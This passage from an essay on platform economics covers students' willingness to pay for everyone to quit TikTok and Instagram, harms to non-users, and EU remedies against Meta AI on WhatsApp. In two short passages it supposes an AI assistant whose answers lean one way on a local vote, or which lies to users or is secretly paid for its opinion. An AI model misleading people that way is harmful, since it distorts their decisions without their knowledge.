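The first row suggests that the average user would be $59 a month worse off if she quit TikTok alone, while the second suggests that she would be $28 better off if everyone else quit too. Both can be true if the worst part of quitting is that everyone else stays. On these figures, being off TikTok is worth $87 more to her when the others are off it too. For Instagram the difference is $57.

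This weakens the argument that staying is evidence of acceptance. The woman who renews her meal planner when three rivals cost about the same probably likes it. But a student who opens TikTok every morning may do so only to avoid being left out. Her staying shows that she prefers using TikTok to being the only one without it, but she may still wish that nobody had it.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the pattern. People usually want more money for giving something up than they would pay to get it, which may inflate the first row. A month without TikTok is also easier to imagine than a month in which a whole college gives it up. These are averages, so some students would have hated to see either app go. But none of this easily explains why average users would pay anything to be rid of an app they use.

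Students at one college also share parties, jokes and gossip to an unusual degree, so the trap may be weaker for other people. It may be weaker still for AI assistants, which people mostly use alone.

Competition could create a similar trap even without a network. Suppose most job applicants start using AI to polish their letters. A woman who writes her own may look careless beside them, so she uses an assistant too, though every applicant might prefer that nobody did. Researchers could test this by asking applicants how much money they would want to give up the assistant while others kept using it, and how much they would pay for everyone to give it up.

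### People who were never there

Students without accounts would have paid more to get rid of TikTok and Instagram than users would. They were already staying off the apps, as critics are often told to do, but that had not solved their problem. The amounts they would have paid don't show why. They may have missed invitations or disliked watching their friends scroll through dinner.

Effects on politics reach further than a college. A retired teacher who has never had a Facebook account could live in a town that argues about a new bypass in a Facebook group. If the angriest posts get the most replies, her councillor might start to sound like them. She would have to move house to get away from the argument, since she never joined the group and so can't leave it. Lazar makes the same point about the woman who never opens Twitter.

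AI assistants could affect her too. If half the town asks the same assistant about the bypass and its answers lean in favour, she may lose the vote to neighbours whose reasons she never hears. On Facebook she could at least ask a friend to show her the posts. Conversations with an assistant are private, so she would find it much harder to learn what it had told people, let alone reply.

Threatening to leave gives a person no influence over a company if she has no subscription to cancel. She can still vote, complain, write to the newspaper or support a law, all of which are forms of voice.

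A sceptic will say that the teacher is asking too much, because everything popular changes life for people who want no part of it. A man who doesn't drive still lives among roads, and he can't demand that his neighbours sell their cars. Non-users also benefit, for instance when a WhatsApp group finds their lost dog. The sceptic seems right if an assistant merely gave the teacher's neighbours good arguments for the bypass. But she has grounds for complaint if it lied to them or the builder secretly paid for its opinion, whether or not the neighbours could have closed the app.

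### Connecting, admitting and separating

Interoperability lets people on different services communicate with each other, as customers of different phone companies can. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, already requires WhatsApp to make this possible for rival messaging services. Someone who dislikes Meta could move to a connected app and still write to her sister on WhatsApp. But Steptoe notes that this duty doesn't cover AI assistants, which is one reason the Commission relied on ordinary competition law against Meta.

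Interoperability would help a person who wants to leave a platform and keep her contacts. It would not get everyone to stop, which is what the students were willing to pay for. They would need a way to leave together. A school that bans phones until three o'clock gives its pupils something like this for part of the day, and no pupil misses out by complying. A similar ban for adults would override the wishes of everyone who likes TikTok, and few free societies would accept that.

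Access duties require a platform's owner to admit competitors. The WhatsApp order is one, and the Commission imposed another on Google in July 2026. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android phone features as its own assistant gets, with most of the changes due by August 2027. Access duties give people more assistants to choose from, but they may also tie people more closely to the platform, because a family that has ChatGPT inside WhatsApp has one more reason to stay there.

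The WhatsApp order might also teach cautious companies the wrong lesson, that they should never open their platforms. A dominant company that has never let competitors in usually has to admit them only if they can't do without access. Steptoe explains that regulators can more easily find an abuse when a company withdraws access it used to give. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, by the blogger escadas, defends the distinction, citing a judgment about Google's Android Auto. On that view, Meta built the interface for other businesses to use, so it can't shut out the ones that compete with it.

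Structural separation goes further by forbidding a platform's owner from running a business that competes with others on the platform. Meta would have to give up either WhatsApp or Meta AI. WhatsApp's owner would then have no assistant of its own to favour, and regulators would have less need to argue with it about fees. But people would be no freer to leave WhatsApp, because their contacts would still be on it. Those who like having an assistant built into their messages might also get a clumsier product. Courts are also reluctant to break up companies. In November 2025 an American judge, James Boasberg, rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that the agency had not proved Meta was still a monopoly.

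### Whether the biggest is the best

A company may dominate a market because people prefer its product. Exit is supposed to let people leave worse products for better ones, and if they agree about which is better, most of them will choose the same one. Treating the company as a wrongdoer would then punish it for making a product people prefer. Companies would also have less reason to build something good if they expected to have to share it with competitors as soon as it succeeded.

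This is a reasonable defence of a company that keeps winning customers who are free to go elsewhere. New users' choices are the best evidence of quality, because new users have no history or habits to lose. A market leader is probably good if people buying their first assistant choose it after trying two others, but its size is much weaker evidence if only people with five years of stored chats choose it. Even new users' choices are poor evidence for a messaging app, since people join whichever one their friends use.

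The defence doesn't cover what Meta did on WhatsApp. People joined WhatsApp to send messages, many of them long before it had an AI assistant, so WhatsApp's popularity is no evidence that Meta AI is better than ChatGPT. If Meta AI is better, it should be able to keep its users when they can message a rival in the same app, as they now can in Europe, where ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp.
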